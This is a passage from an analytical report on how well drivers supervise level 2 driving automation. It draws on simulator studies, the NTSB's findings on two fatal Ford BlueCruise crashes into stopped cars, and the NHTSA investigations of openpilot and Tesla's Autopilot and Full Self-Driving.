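Mole and colleagues regard their percentages as a lower limit for real driving. Drivers knew that failures were coming, saw dozens of them, and had no traffic and little else to look at. But the simulator lacked motion and vehicle sounds, both of which can help a driver feel that a car is going off course. On balance, the drivers were about as ready as a supervising driver can be, and they went off the road in only 0.25% of trials.

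A steering failure is also easier to notice than a missed obstacle. When a car turns at slightly the wrong rate, the road immediately starts to slide across the windscreen, and the sideways error grows roughly with the square of the time since the failure began. In the 4.7-second failure, the average driver took over after 2.7 seconds, when the car had covered about a third of the distance to the edge. During that time, the driver had watched the error grow and could compare the car's path with the road.

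A car that has failed to detect a stopped van gives no such cue until it should start braking. Before then, the driver has none of the evidence that Mole's drivers added up, so their reaction times can't simply be applied to a missed obstacle.

Some evidence suggests that level 2 automation delays drivers' responses more when a hazard is ahead than when the car is pushed sideways. An earlier study by Young and colleagues found that drivers using level 2 automation braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than manual drivers when the system failed to respond to a braking car in front. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, a sudden crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane, and level 2 drivers steered about 0.6 seconds later than manual drivers (1.27 seconds compared with 0.69). The two studies used different drivers and situations, so the comparison only suggests that obstacles are harder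 to respond to and does not measure how much harder.

### Hands-free drivers who caught the drift

Studies closer to the car industry have produced more encouraging results. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, reports an experiment that BMW ran on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. Twenty people, 12 of whom had never used level 2 automation, let the car drive hands-free at about 65 to 70 mph. A safety driver in the passenger seat secretly made the car drift towards the right shoulder twice, first with an urgent takeover request and then, about 20 minutes later, with no warning.

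Every driver steered back after both drifts, and none lost control. Reaction times for the 18 drivers with usable video ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, and drivers reacted more slowly without the warning. The warned drift always came first, so by the unwarned drift drivers had practised and knew that the car could drift. They were still slower, which suggests that the comparison understates the warning's benefit.

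In interviews afterwards, eight of the 18 participants, seven of them first-time users, said that the system was responsible for the driving, and four believed it would always warn them early if they had to step in. They still grabbed the wheel as quickly as the situation demanded. Witt and colleagues think that people react instinctively to an immediate threat, whoever they believe is responsible. That is plausible when the car is heading for the shoulder, because the correct response is obvious, but a driver who expects a warning has a reason to wait when approaching a stopped van.

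The conditions also favoured success. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive and the road ahead was clear. Several cars crossed the lane marking with one wheel, which was harmless because the shoulder was empty. Some drivers corrected so strongly that the safety driver helped steady the car. The experiment shows that attentive drivers whose hands are off the wheel can catch a drift, but it can't show how often owners would be attentive when one happened.

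The German car industry association VDA commissioned a much larger project from the engineering company fka, with RWTH Aachen University and the Technical University of Munich. It compared a level 2 system that required hands on the wheel, and checked for them, with a hands-free one that used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, as some production cars do. Across a road trial and four simulator studies, fka found that drivers of the hands-free system did not take systematically longer to intervene. fka argues that the camera kept these drivers looking at the road, which made up for the time they needed to reach for the wheel. They also put their hands back on the wheel in advance when they could see roadworks coming.

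| Simulator situation | Success with hands on the wheel | Success with hands-free driving and gaze monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks or end of lane | 111 of 116 (96%) | 131 of 133 (98%) |
| Car ahead pulls out and reveals an obstacle | 59 of 60 (98%) | 92 of 97 (95%) |
| Lane drift | 77 of 77 (100%) | 73 of 74 (99%) |

The second row resembles Volvo's experiments, in which 28% of drivers crashed. fka reports no clear sign that drivers were waiting for the car to act, but its drivers had more help than Volvo's. In one fka study, the car began emergency braking if the driver had done nothing within five seconds of the situation becoming visible, whereas Volvo's drivers had 2.5 seconds of clear view and no help. In another, the car asked the driver to take over. The high success rates therefore don't show that drivers would cope with an obstacle the car had missed entirely. The hands-free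 group did slightly worse in the situation for which drivers had no chance to prepare, but a difference of four collisions could easily be chance.

The fka study compared two ways of supervising. For most situations, it did not test whether either group did as well as people driving manually. It supports the narrower claim that a car with good gaze monitoring doesn't need to require hands on the wheel, which agrees with Volvo's finding that holding the wheel made no clear difference.

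Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, got a much worse result with a harder steering failure. They first drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla on a winding country road and recorded how the level 2 systems failed. The systems are allowed to steer only up to a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. At 80 km/h, a bend with a radius under about 165 metres requires more, so the car runs wide. The warning to take over appeared only after the car had crossed the centre line.

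The researchers then reproduced this failure in a simulator, with oncoming traffic. None of the 32 participants kept the car out of the oncoming lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, including the time to get their hands to the wheel. For comparison, Paula and colleagues expect a manual driver to need 0.6 to 1.2 seconds in an urgent, surprising situation.

These reaction times are similar to the slower ones in Phoenix. Much of the disagreement comes from what the experimenters counted as success. In Phoenix, a wheel over the line was acceptable because the shoulder was empty. In fka's lane-drift test, a driver succeeded as long as the car did not touch the barrier. On a two-lane country road, crossing the line by the same distance puts the car in front of oncoming traffic. A delay of about a second and a half can be safe on one road and fatal on another, so it makes little sense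 to call drivers "able to control" a failure without saying where it happens.

Paula and colleagues also tested phantom braking, in which the car brakes for something that isn't there. To override it, the driver has to press the accelerator, the opposite of what most people do in an emergency. Twenty-five of the 32 participants could not do this, even though the researchers had given half of the participants the kind of explanation found in a car's manual. A display that showed what the car was braking for might help drivers recognise the mistake, but they would still have to know to press the accelerator.

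### Can a car measure readiness?

If the same driver can be quick on one occasion and slow on the next, a car would ideally measure the driver's state at the time. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, July 2026) tested several candidate measures on 38 drivers in a simulator at Villanova University. The measures were skin conductance (which rises with sweating and arousal), variation in heart rate, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, and drivers' own ratings of their workload. While the car drove, participants did nothing else, held a conversation or did a memory task.

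Every takeover began with a spoken request from the car, so the drivers never had to discover a failure for themselves. The automation is called "semi-automated" in the paper, but the arrangement is closer to level 3. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, or a crashed car blocking a lane.

The kind of hazard affected how long drivers took to deal with it far more than the task did. Drivers took about 15 seconds with the pedestrian and 8.6 with the crashed car, measured from first touching the controls to getting past the hazard or stopping. Unlike a crashed car, a pedestrian may keep moving, so drivers have to go on adjusting. The conversation and the memory task made no measurable difference to the time taken, although they had some smaller effects on how drivers braked. Timing began only when the driver first acted, so it doesn't measure how quickly people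 notice a hazard or respond to a request, and the result doesn't contradict Mole's finding that a memory task delays takeover.

Unexpectedly, drivers rated mental demand and effort as lower with the memory task than when they only watched the road, and some of the brain and skin readings were lower too. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching automation with nothing else to do is itself a strain, because the driver has to stay alert for a rare event. They also consider that drivers may have neglected the extra tasks to watch the road. If the first explanation is right, a monitoring system that treats a quiet, watching driver as calm and ready may be using the wrong baseline.

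Drivers had fewer skin-conductance responses in total during the extra tasks, but the number per minute did not change significantly, so differences in recording length could explain at least some of the drop. Variation in heart rate showed no reliable overall effect. The brain readings were significantly lower in only some combinations of task and hazard, and the researchers had to discard nine participants' brain data. These results compare average readings between conditions, but to be useful in a car, a reading would have to predict whether the individual driver will take over late or clumsily.

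Azimi and colleagues recommend that cars identify the type of hazard ahead and ask for a takeover earlier when the hazard is a pedestrian. A car can do this only for a pedestrian it has detected. If it misses the pedestrian, a readiness sensor could at most keep the driver watching the road, but the Leeds drivers responded late even though they were already looking at the pedestrian.

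## The Ford BlueCruise crashes into stopped vehicles

In early 2024, two drivers using Ford's hands-free level 2 system, BlueCruise, hit stationary cars on US highways at more than 70 mph. The crashes, eight days apart in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killed three people. Unlike the participants in most of the experiments, these drivers had no particular reason to expect a failure. Both cars recorded where the driver was looking in the last five seconds before impact.

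The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes from the cars' records, physical evidence and witness accounts. Each driver was in a 2022 Mustang Mach-E, which has a camera behind the windscreen, a medium-range radar at the front and four short-range radars at the corners. On highways that Ford has mapped and approved, the driver can let go of the wheel at up to 80 mph while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking.

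| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45, in a work zone) |
| Clear view of the stopped car, without other traffic | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Driver's gaze in the last five seconds | Centre screen for 4 seconds, road for 1 | Towards the windscreen throughout, probably at a phone |
| Alerts to look at the road in the last 30 seconds | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
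| Braking or evasive steering by the driver | None | None |
| Braking or evasive steering by the car | None | None |
| Deaths | Driver of the stopped car | Drivers of both stopped cars |

### San Antonio

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station at 9:48 pm, in the centre lane of a straight, lit highway with little traffic. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane, probably with at least some of its rear lights on. The NTSB could not establish why it had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit.

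A woman driving a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford came upon the Honda and moved quickly into the right-hand lane. She saw the crash in her mirror between 5 and 15 seconds later. NTSB rules out a "cut-out", in which a vehicle moves aside and suddenly exposes a stopped one, because the Ford was not directly behind the Chevrolet and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda from about 400 metres away. The crash therefore only partly resembles the event in Volvo's experiments.

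In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the centre screen for a total of 4 seconds and at the road for 1 second, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Including the glances that had triggered the two alerts, the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

Of those three looks at the road, only the first came early enough for him to stop. It began 3.6 seconds before impact, when the Honda was about 120 metres away. Braking at 8 metres per second squared from 74.7 mph takes 70 metres, so he had roughly 1.5 seconds to start braking. But during that 0.4-second look, the Honda's image grew by only about a tenth of a degree, and NTSB regards that growth as the main cue that the Honda was stationary. By the second look, the Honda was 53 metres away and braking could only have made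 the crash less severe, although he might still have been able to swerve.

Expectation also affects what a driver can take in from a short glance. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments in which people watched brief clips of driving scenes. Viewers could usually detect a hazard in less than half a second when half the clips contained one, but they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% did. A driver on a quiet highway at night is much closer to the 1% condition.

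### Philadelphia

At 3:16 am on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, a Toyota Prius was stopped in the left lane after breaking down, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The driver of a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford then struck the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver was getting out.

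The road curved and passed over a slight crest, but drivers had a clear view of at least 160 metres. Covering that distance takes about five seconds at the Ford's speed and almost eight at the 45 mph limit. The Genesis may have hidden the stopped cars for part of that time. The Ford's main recorder kept only the last two seconds before impact, so the NTSB could not tell when the Genesis changed lanes or whether this crash was a cut-out.

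The 23-year-old driver had been drinking. NTSB estimates from a hospital test three and a half hours after the crash that her blood alcohol level when she crashed was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A later test also found the main active chemical in cannabis, but regular users can have it in their blood long after the effects have worn off.

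The gaze camera recorded her as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. A still image from two seconds before impact shows a dark, rectangular object in her left hand, near the top of the steering wheel. Phone records show no call or text message at that moment, but investigators could not examine the phone to see whether she was using an app.

### The probable causes

NTSB attributes both crashes mainly to the drivers. In San Antonio, the probable cause was that the driver failed to respond because overreliance on the automation had led to distraction, likely by the navigation display. The system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane, which may have resulted from its driver's impairment.

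In the Philadelphia crash, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, likely from her phone. NTSB again attributes the distraction to overreliance on the automation, and this time also to misuse of it. The contributing causes were her speed, 27 mph above the limit, and Ford's failure to make BlueCruise work properly with its own speed-limiting function.

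That function, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, reads speed limits from signs and a map, but a driver can use BlueCruise without it. Drivers can also set the function to allow speeds up to 20 mph above the limit. NTSB infers that the function was off in Philadelphia, because it should have held the car to 65 mph at most.

Overreliance is harder to establish than the rest. Both drivers had received alerts, kept looking elsewhere, and left the car to drive itself, which fits overreliance. But neither gave NTSB an interview, and people also look at screens and phones, and drive drunk, in cars without automation. Two crashes are not enough to tell whether these drivers would have behaved better without BlueCruise.

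It is also odd that the NTSB lists the failure to detect the stopped car as a contributing cause only for the San Antonio crash. In that car, the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved nothing about the crash, whereas the Philadelphia car has a partial record of its sensors missing the Elantra.

### The 65 mph limit

Ford designed the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle when the Mach-E is traveling above 65 mph, even if the sensors have detected that vehicle. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving, so the rule does not apply when a car that the Mach-E is following brakes to a halt.

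In both situations, the driver ends up seeing a stopped car in the lane. Drivers in Itoh's simulator experiment failed to tell the two situations apart, and after months of ordinary traffic a Mach-E owner could likewise come to expect too much of the system. The speed threshold makes the limit even harder to learn from experience, because the car may brake for a stationary vehicle at 60 mph but not at 70.

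The owner's manual did not mention the rule. It warned that adaptive cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", which doesn't tell a driver that speed matters. Its description of the separate collision warning and emergency braking systems could even suggest that speed doesn't matter, because it said that they detect both moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. It did caution that they might have difficulty detecting vehicles without tail lights at night.

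BlueCruise allows hands-free driving up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph a driver can have their hands off the wheel while the cruise control will not slow for a stationary vehicle. The speed limit in San Antonio was 70 mph, so a driver there could be in that range without speeding.

### Ford's reasons

Ford told the NTSB it chose the limit to avoid false alarms. The sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped vehicle, and a car that brakes suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind it. According to Ford, the risk of misidentifying an object grows with distance, and a faster car has to identify objects from further away. Ford believes its approach is consistent with the rest of the industry.

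The problem comes partly from how radar works. Radar measures an object's approach speed well, so a moving car stands out from its surroundings. A stopped car approaches at the Ford's own speed, as do signs and bridges, so the software has to separate them by position, which gets harder with distance. A one-degree error in direction shifts an object's apparent position sideways by 0.9 metres at a range of 50 metres and by 2.6 metres at 150 metres. The larger shift is enough to make a roadside sign appear to be in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

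At higher speeds, the car must also start braking farther from a stopped vehicle. If adaptive cruise control brakes at a gentle 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 141 metres to stop from 65 mph and 186 metres from 74.7 mph. The Mach-E's recorder lists a vehicle ahead only when the sensors have detected one within 150 metres.

Stopped vehicles are also rare compared with the things that resemble them. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs, bridges and posts for every vehicle standing in its lane, and the software mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a stopped vehicle. The car would then brake unnecessarily ten times for every real obstacle. These numbers are invented, but even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms when real obstacles are rare. Drivers may not be able to correct a false alarm, as most of Paula's participants could not override phantom braking.

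Ford's argument is a good reason for caution about automatic braking at high speed, but a weaker one for allowing hands-free driving at those speeds or leaving the limit out of the manual. Ford could have kept its false-alarm rate low and capped hands-free driving at 65 mph, though this would have made the product less convenient, since many US highways have speed limits of 70 mph or more.

### Emergency braking

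Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars, and the 65 mph rule did not apply to it. The car combines the radar and camera data into a single estimate with a confidence score from 0 to 5, and brakes only at 5. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like these, at night and at high speed.

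The Philadelphia recorder shows how far the car was from that threshold. Five times a second, it logs only the vehicle the software has identified ahead in the Ford's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Approximate distance to the Elantra | Vehicle recorded ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | 64 and 57 metres | A moving car 71 metres away and well to the right, probably the Genesis |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 51 to 19 metres | None |
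| 0.4 | 13 metres | A stationary car 15 metres away |
| 0.2 | 6 metres | A stationary car 8 metres away |

The record shows an empty lane for at least a second while the Elantra stood in it. The confidence score was 0 throughout. The camera software never registered a threat, although the camera's image from one second before impact shows the car and what seems to be a person beside it. The NTSB thinks the detection 0.4 seconds before impact came from the radar alone. The software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, and the recorder does not show whether the driver received it.

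Braking would have helped even when it was too late to stop. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit an obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking hard 146 feet (45 metres), or about 1.3 seconds, before it. In crash data the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. Above 65 mph, a Mach-E driver facing a stationary vehicle depended on an emergency system that Ford did not expect to work at night.

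### What a display could have shown

The 65 mph rule is a real case in which a car can detect an obstacle but not act on it. At 70 mph, the sensors could register a stopped van correctly and the display could draw it in the right place, but the cruise control would still hold the car's speed. A driver who saw the van on the screen might assume the car was responding to it, so an accurate display could make the driver less ready to take over.

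Neither crash is clear evidence of that sequence. In San Antonio, nobody knows whether the car detected the Honda. In Philadelphia, the car in effect did not detect the Elantra until the last 0.4 seconds, and it did not brake after that.

There is also no record of what either instrument panel showed about the traffic ahead. NTSB describes the panel's icons for hands-free and hands-on driving and its alerts to the driver, but does not mention any picture of other vehicles. If the Philadelphia panel showed vehicles ahead based on the same data that the recorder saved, the lane would have looked empty until the Ford was about 15 metres from the Elantra. This is a guess, because the car also tracks objects that the recorder does not save.

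A display could show drivers the 65 mph rule, but not a car that the software has missed. The software contains the rule and has the car's speed, so whenever the driver passes 65 mph, it could display a message that the cruise control will not brake for stationary vehicles, without having to detect one. A drawing of the planned path, like the one tested in Guangzhou, could show that the car will not brake for a particular obstacle, provided that the car had detected it. Drivers might learn to ignore a message that appears on every highway trip, and it would not have helped a driver who was looking at her phone.

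### Why the gaze camera counted both drivers as attentive

BlueCruise gives its first alert after a driver has looked away from the road for five straight seconds. At 74.7 mph, the car covers 167 metres in that time. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the first alert is only visual, and the chime follows three seconds later, by which time the car has gone 267 metres. The alerts then become more urgent, and if the driver still doesn't look up, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

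At 72.4 mph, the car in Philadelphia would travel 162 metres during this five-second allowance. The driver's clear view of the road was about 160 metres, so a driver who looked down just as the Elantra came into sight could have hit it without receiving any alert. At 45 mph, the same glance would have left almost 60 metres, more than twice the distance needed to stop once the brakes were on.

The timer also resets too easily, because a 0.2-second look at the road restarts the five seconds. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2, and spend 96% of the drive looking elsewhere without an alert. The San Antonio driver's glances away from the road were much shorter than 4.8 seconds, so they were nowhere near long enough to trigger an alert. In the last five seconds before the crash, the system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

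A test after the Philadelphia crash revealed a different weakness. NTSB and Ford seated a man in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the Philadelphia driver's and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system classed his gaze as directed at the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can estimate the direction of the driver's gaze but can't see what is between the wheel and the windscreen. The test used only one person, who was three inches taller than the driver, but it shows that the error is possible.

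fka's good results with hands-free driving depended on a gaze camera, and the Ford crashes show how much such a camera depends on the rules behind it. Stricter rules would help with distraction, but Ford's gaze camera was not designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. Nor would they have helped the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle they were looking at.

### Recommendations and crash data

The NTSB made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to have its driver monitoring count repeated short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and alert drivers early enough to minimize the time they spend looking away from the road. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to reduce how far drivers can exceed the speed limit.

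Three recommendations went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Under them, all new level 2 cars would have similar driver monitoring, crash recorders would include data on the automation, and cars would notify the manufacturer after a serious crash. The sixth recommendation is for the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines on level 2 design, including top speeds that match what the systems can do.

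That last request comes closest to addressing the 65 mph problem. None of the six requests is for Ford to change the rule or tell owners about it, and none covers how a car should display what it has detected. These omissions are surprising because NTSB itself says that expecting drivers to understand such limits while judging the risks of speeding "is not an effective safety strategy".

In letters dated 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) asked Ford, NHTSA and the department to reply within 90 days. NHTSA had already told investigators in July 2025 that it had enough expertise to write performance standards for driver monitoring on its own. But that same year it dropped a plan to extend the rules on crash recorders to partial automation, which NTSB had been requesting since 2017.

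Without such records, it is hard to know how common these crashes are. Manufacturers must report serious crashes involving level 2 systems to NHTSA, but they can report only the crashes they learn about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB called. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents and Tesla 2,439. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmit automatically, and NTSB doubts that differences between the systems can explain such a large gap. The totals therefore can't be used to compare the safety of the two companies' cars.

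### The openpilot inquiry

In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into similar crashes involving openpilot, driving software from Comma.ai that owners add to an existing car by fitting a small device. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that over 30,000 vehicles are equipped with it. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the five crashes killed three people and injured 11.

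*第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), an account of the inquiry by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that all the crashes involved a failure to detect or respond to a slow or stopped vehicle in the same lane. In what appears to be one of the fatal cases, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on in Louisiana in February 2026. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died.

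Like BlueCruise, openpilot combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring and uses a camera to check for distraction. Comma.ai was more open than Ford about the limitation. According to IT之家, the company states on its website that stopped vehicles in the lane may affect the cruise control's performance, and that it deliberately limits how hard openpilot can brake. Drivers who had read this would know that stopped vehicles were a problem, but not whether openpilot had detected the one in front of them.

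NHTSA's wording, "detect or respond", doesn't specify whether detection or response failed. The failure may differ between crashes, because users can modify openpilot's code and some of the cars may have been running altered versions. The Toyota in Louisiana was using one called FrogPilot, so investigators will have to distinguish faults in Comma.ai's software from those caused by other people's changes.

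## Tesla's on-screen view of the road and the federal investigations

A Tesla continuously shows the driver a drawing of the road and the objects its software has detected. Tesla sells two level 2 systems. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, which Tesla calls Autosteer, and Tesla intends it for multi-lane roads with clear markings. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also turns at junctions, stops at traffic lights and follows a route on any type of road.

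### What the screen draws

The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's Model S owner's manual describes an on-screen picture of the roadway with detected vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and kerbs. Full Self-Driving (FSD) builds its model of the surroundings from cameras on the front, rear and both sides of the car. A 2025 version of the Model X manual adds that a blue line shows the driving path.

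| On the screen | What Tesla says it means | What the driver still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or kerb | The software has detected it | Whether the car will slow down or steer around it |
| A highlighted object | FSD is treating it as a priority in controlling the car | Whether the response will be strong enough |
| A blue line | The car's driving path | Whether that path is safe |
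| Blue arrows in the lane | The car is slowing for traffic ahead | Whether it will slow enough |

The enthusiast site Not Tesla App's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean* lists further objects from early test versions of FSD, such as poles and speed bumps. Rubbish bins and traffic cones also appeared without FSD. The car drew a cone for construction barrels and sometimes for mailboxes. According to InsideEVs, Tesla called the FSD picture "mind of car" and described it as an upgrade that showed more information than the earlier display.

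The highlights and arrows come closest to showing what a driver approaching a stopped van needs to know, because they indicate how the car is responding as well as what it has detected. If the screen draws the van without a highlight, the driver might have reason to brake. But Tesla does not say in the manual how early a highlight appears. If the arrows appear only when the car starts slowing, they add little to what the driver can already feel.

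Tesla also tells drivers never to predict where FSD will stop or continue through an intersection, because its behaviour may seem inconsistent. This advice is hard to follow, because a driver who makes no prediction has to treat every red light as one the car might run, and either brake for all of them or wait to see whether the car stops.

### Why the picture and the driving can disagree

Tesla warns that the on-screen picture "may not be a holistic representation" of what FSD takes into account, and that FSD uses camera data the screen may not show. The car can therefore respond to an object that is missing from the screen.

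The screen can differ from what the car responds to for several reasons. A display has a limited set of symbols, so the car might steer around a fallen mattress that it has no symbol for. Designers also have to set a confidence threshold for showing an object, since drawing every low-confidence detection would make the screen flicker. The driving software may use a different threshold. Ford's emergency braking, for example, acted only at the highest of six confidence scores, and a display with a lower threshold would show objects that the car was not going to brake for.

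The software may not work from a list of objects. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of FSD describe its city-street software as a single "end-to-end" neural network, which learns from video to turn camera images into driving. In such a design, the on-screen picture can be a separate output from the same images, so a pedestrian could affect the steering without appearing on the screen, or appear there without affecting the steering.

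Tesla does not explain in the manual how confident the software must be before it draws an object, how long the drawing lags behind the cameras, or how far the display and the driving software rely on the same data. Without this information, a driver cannot tell whether the car has failed to detect an object missing from the screen or has detected it but not drawn it.

### How owners judge the system

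Mica Endsley, whose definition of situation awareness appears above, drove a Tesla Model S for six months and described the experience in *Autonomous Driving Systems* (2017). She had trouble forming a mental model of the automation and was sometimes confused about which mode the car was in. Her awareness of the road also became more variable. She was the only driver in the study, and a typical owner might do worse because she is an expert on automation.

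For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 people who used Autopilot and the test version of FSD. With Autopilot, drivers grew complacent over time, and some let their minds wander or fell asleep. FSD made them more stressed, because they had to be ready for it to do something unsafe at any moment. This fits Koopman's argument that drivers supervise a system less well as it becomes more reliable, although the study relied on drivers' own accounts and did not measure their driving.

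Neither study compared drivers with and without the picture, so they can't show whether it improves drivers' judgement. It might help a driver whose car slows for no visible reason, by showing a phantom object that the driver recognises as a mistake. But a driver who sees dozens of cars drawn correctly every day might conclude that the car detects everything, and would have few chances to learn otherwise, because most missed objects never lead to a crash. Checking the screen also takes time, and at 70 mph the car travels 31 metres during a one-second look.

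### Autopilot crashes with the hazard in view

NHTSA closed a long investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. Its report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path.

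Investigators examined 143 of these frontal crashes in detail, and 109 had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 (17%) |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 (37%) |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 (39%) |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 (7%) |

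In 59 of the 109 crashes (54%), the hazard was in view for at least five seconds, twice as long as the final clear view in Volvo's experiments. At 70 mph, a driver who sees a stationary obstacle five seconds away can wait about three seconds before braking hard and still stop in time. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could establish the driver's response, the driver braked less than one second before impact or not at all.

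NHTSA concludes that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged, and that Autopilot's warnings did not keep their attention on the road even when they met Tesla's monitoring criteria. That is probably right for many of the crashes, but the published figures do not show where the drivers were looking. Drivers in Volvo's study hit an obstacle while looking at it, so some of the Tesla drivers may also have been watching the road and waiting for the car to act.

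The 54% is also not a failure rate, because NHTSA examined only crashes, and drivers who see a hazard early and brake usually do not end up in crash data. The investigators did not publish what the screens showed, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the obstacles were missing from them.

In another 111 crashes, the car drifted off the road after the driver turned the wheel enough to switch off Autosteer, apparently without meaning to or noticing, while cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off. A display could have revealed that Autosteer was off, because the software had registered the change.

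NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to steer, and that steering switched Autosteer off. Other companies' systems paused lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it. Tesla's design therefore gave drivers a reason not to make the small steering corrections that would have kept them involved.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and reduce confusion about modes. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do. It also opened a separate inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

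### Cameras that degrade without a warning

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating FSD. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency initially asked whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more intensive stage that can lead to a recall. By then, it had narrowed the alleged defect to a failure to detect when the cameras were degraded and to warn the driver.

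Recognising a degraded camera is a different task from detecting a van. Tesla developed separate software for this task when it began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone. Tesla tells owners in the manual for older Model S cars that a message appears if a camera is obstructed or blinded.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so a screen that drew only detected vehicles would have shown the lane as empty.

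The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, and NHTSA is reviewing six more crashes that may be related. NHTSA believes the count may be too low because limitations in Tesla's data prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently. Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the pedestrian's death to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

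An alert can also come too late to help. Suppose a car at 70 mph enters a dust cloud with a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead, or 4.8 seconds away. If the software takes two seconds to recognise the dust and sound a chime, the driver has 0.8 seconds left to start braking hard enough to stop in time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks how long the software takes to recognise the dust after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off.

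According to the same letter, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. This made the warning easier to miss, because a driver who is watching the road, as Tesla instructs, may not notice a silent message on a screen. Tesla might have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore a chime that sounds whenever they drive into low sun. NHTSA asked for the studies behind the decision.

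Like Ford, Tesla has to trade off false alarms against misses. NHTSA asked for counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and asked whether changes to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility had made FSD miss more real hazards.

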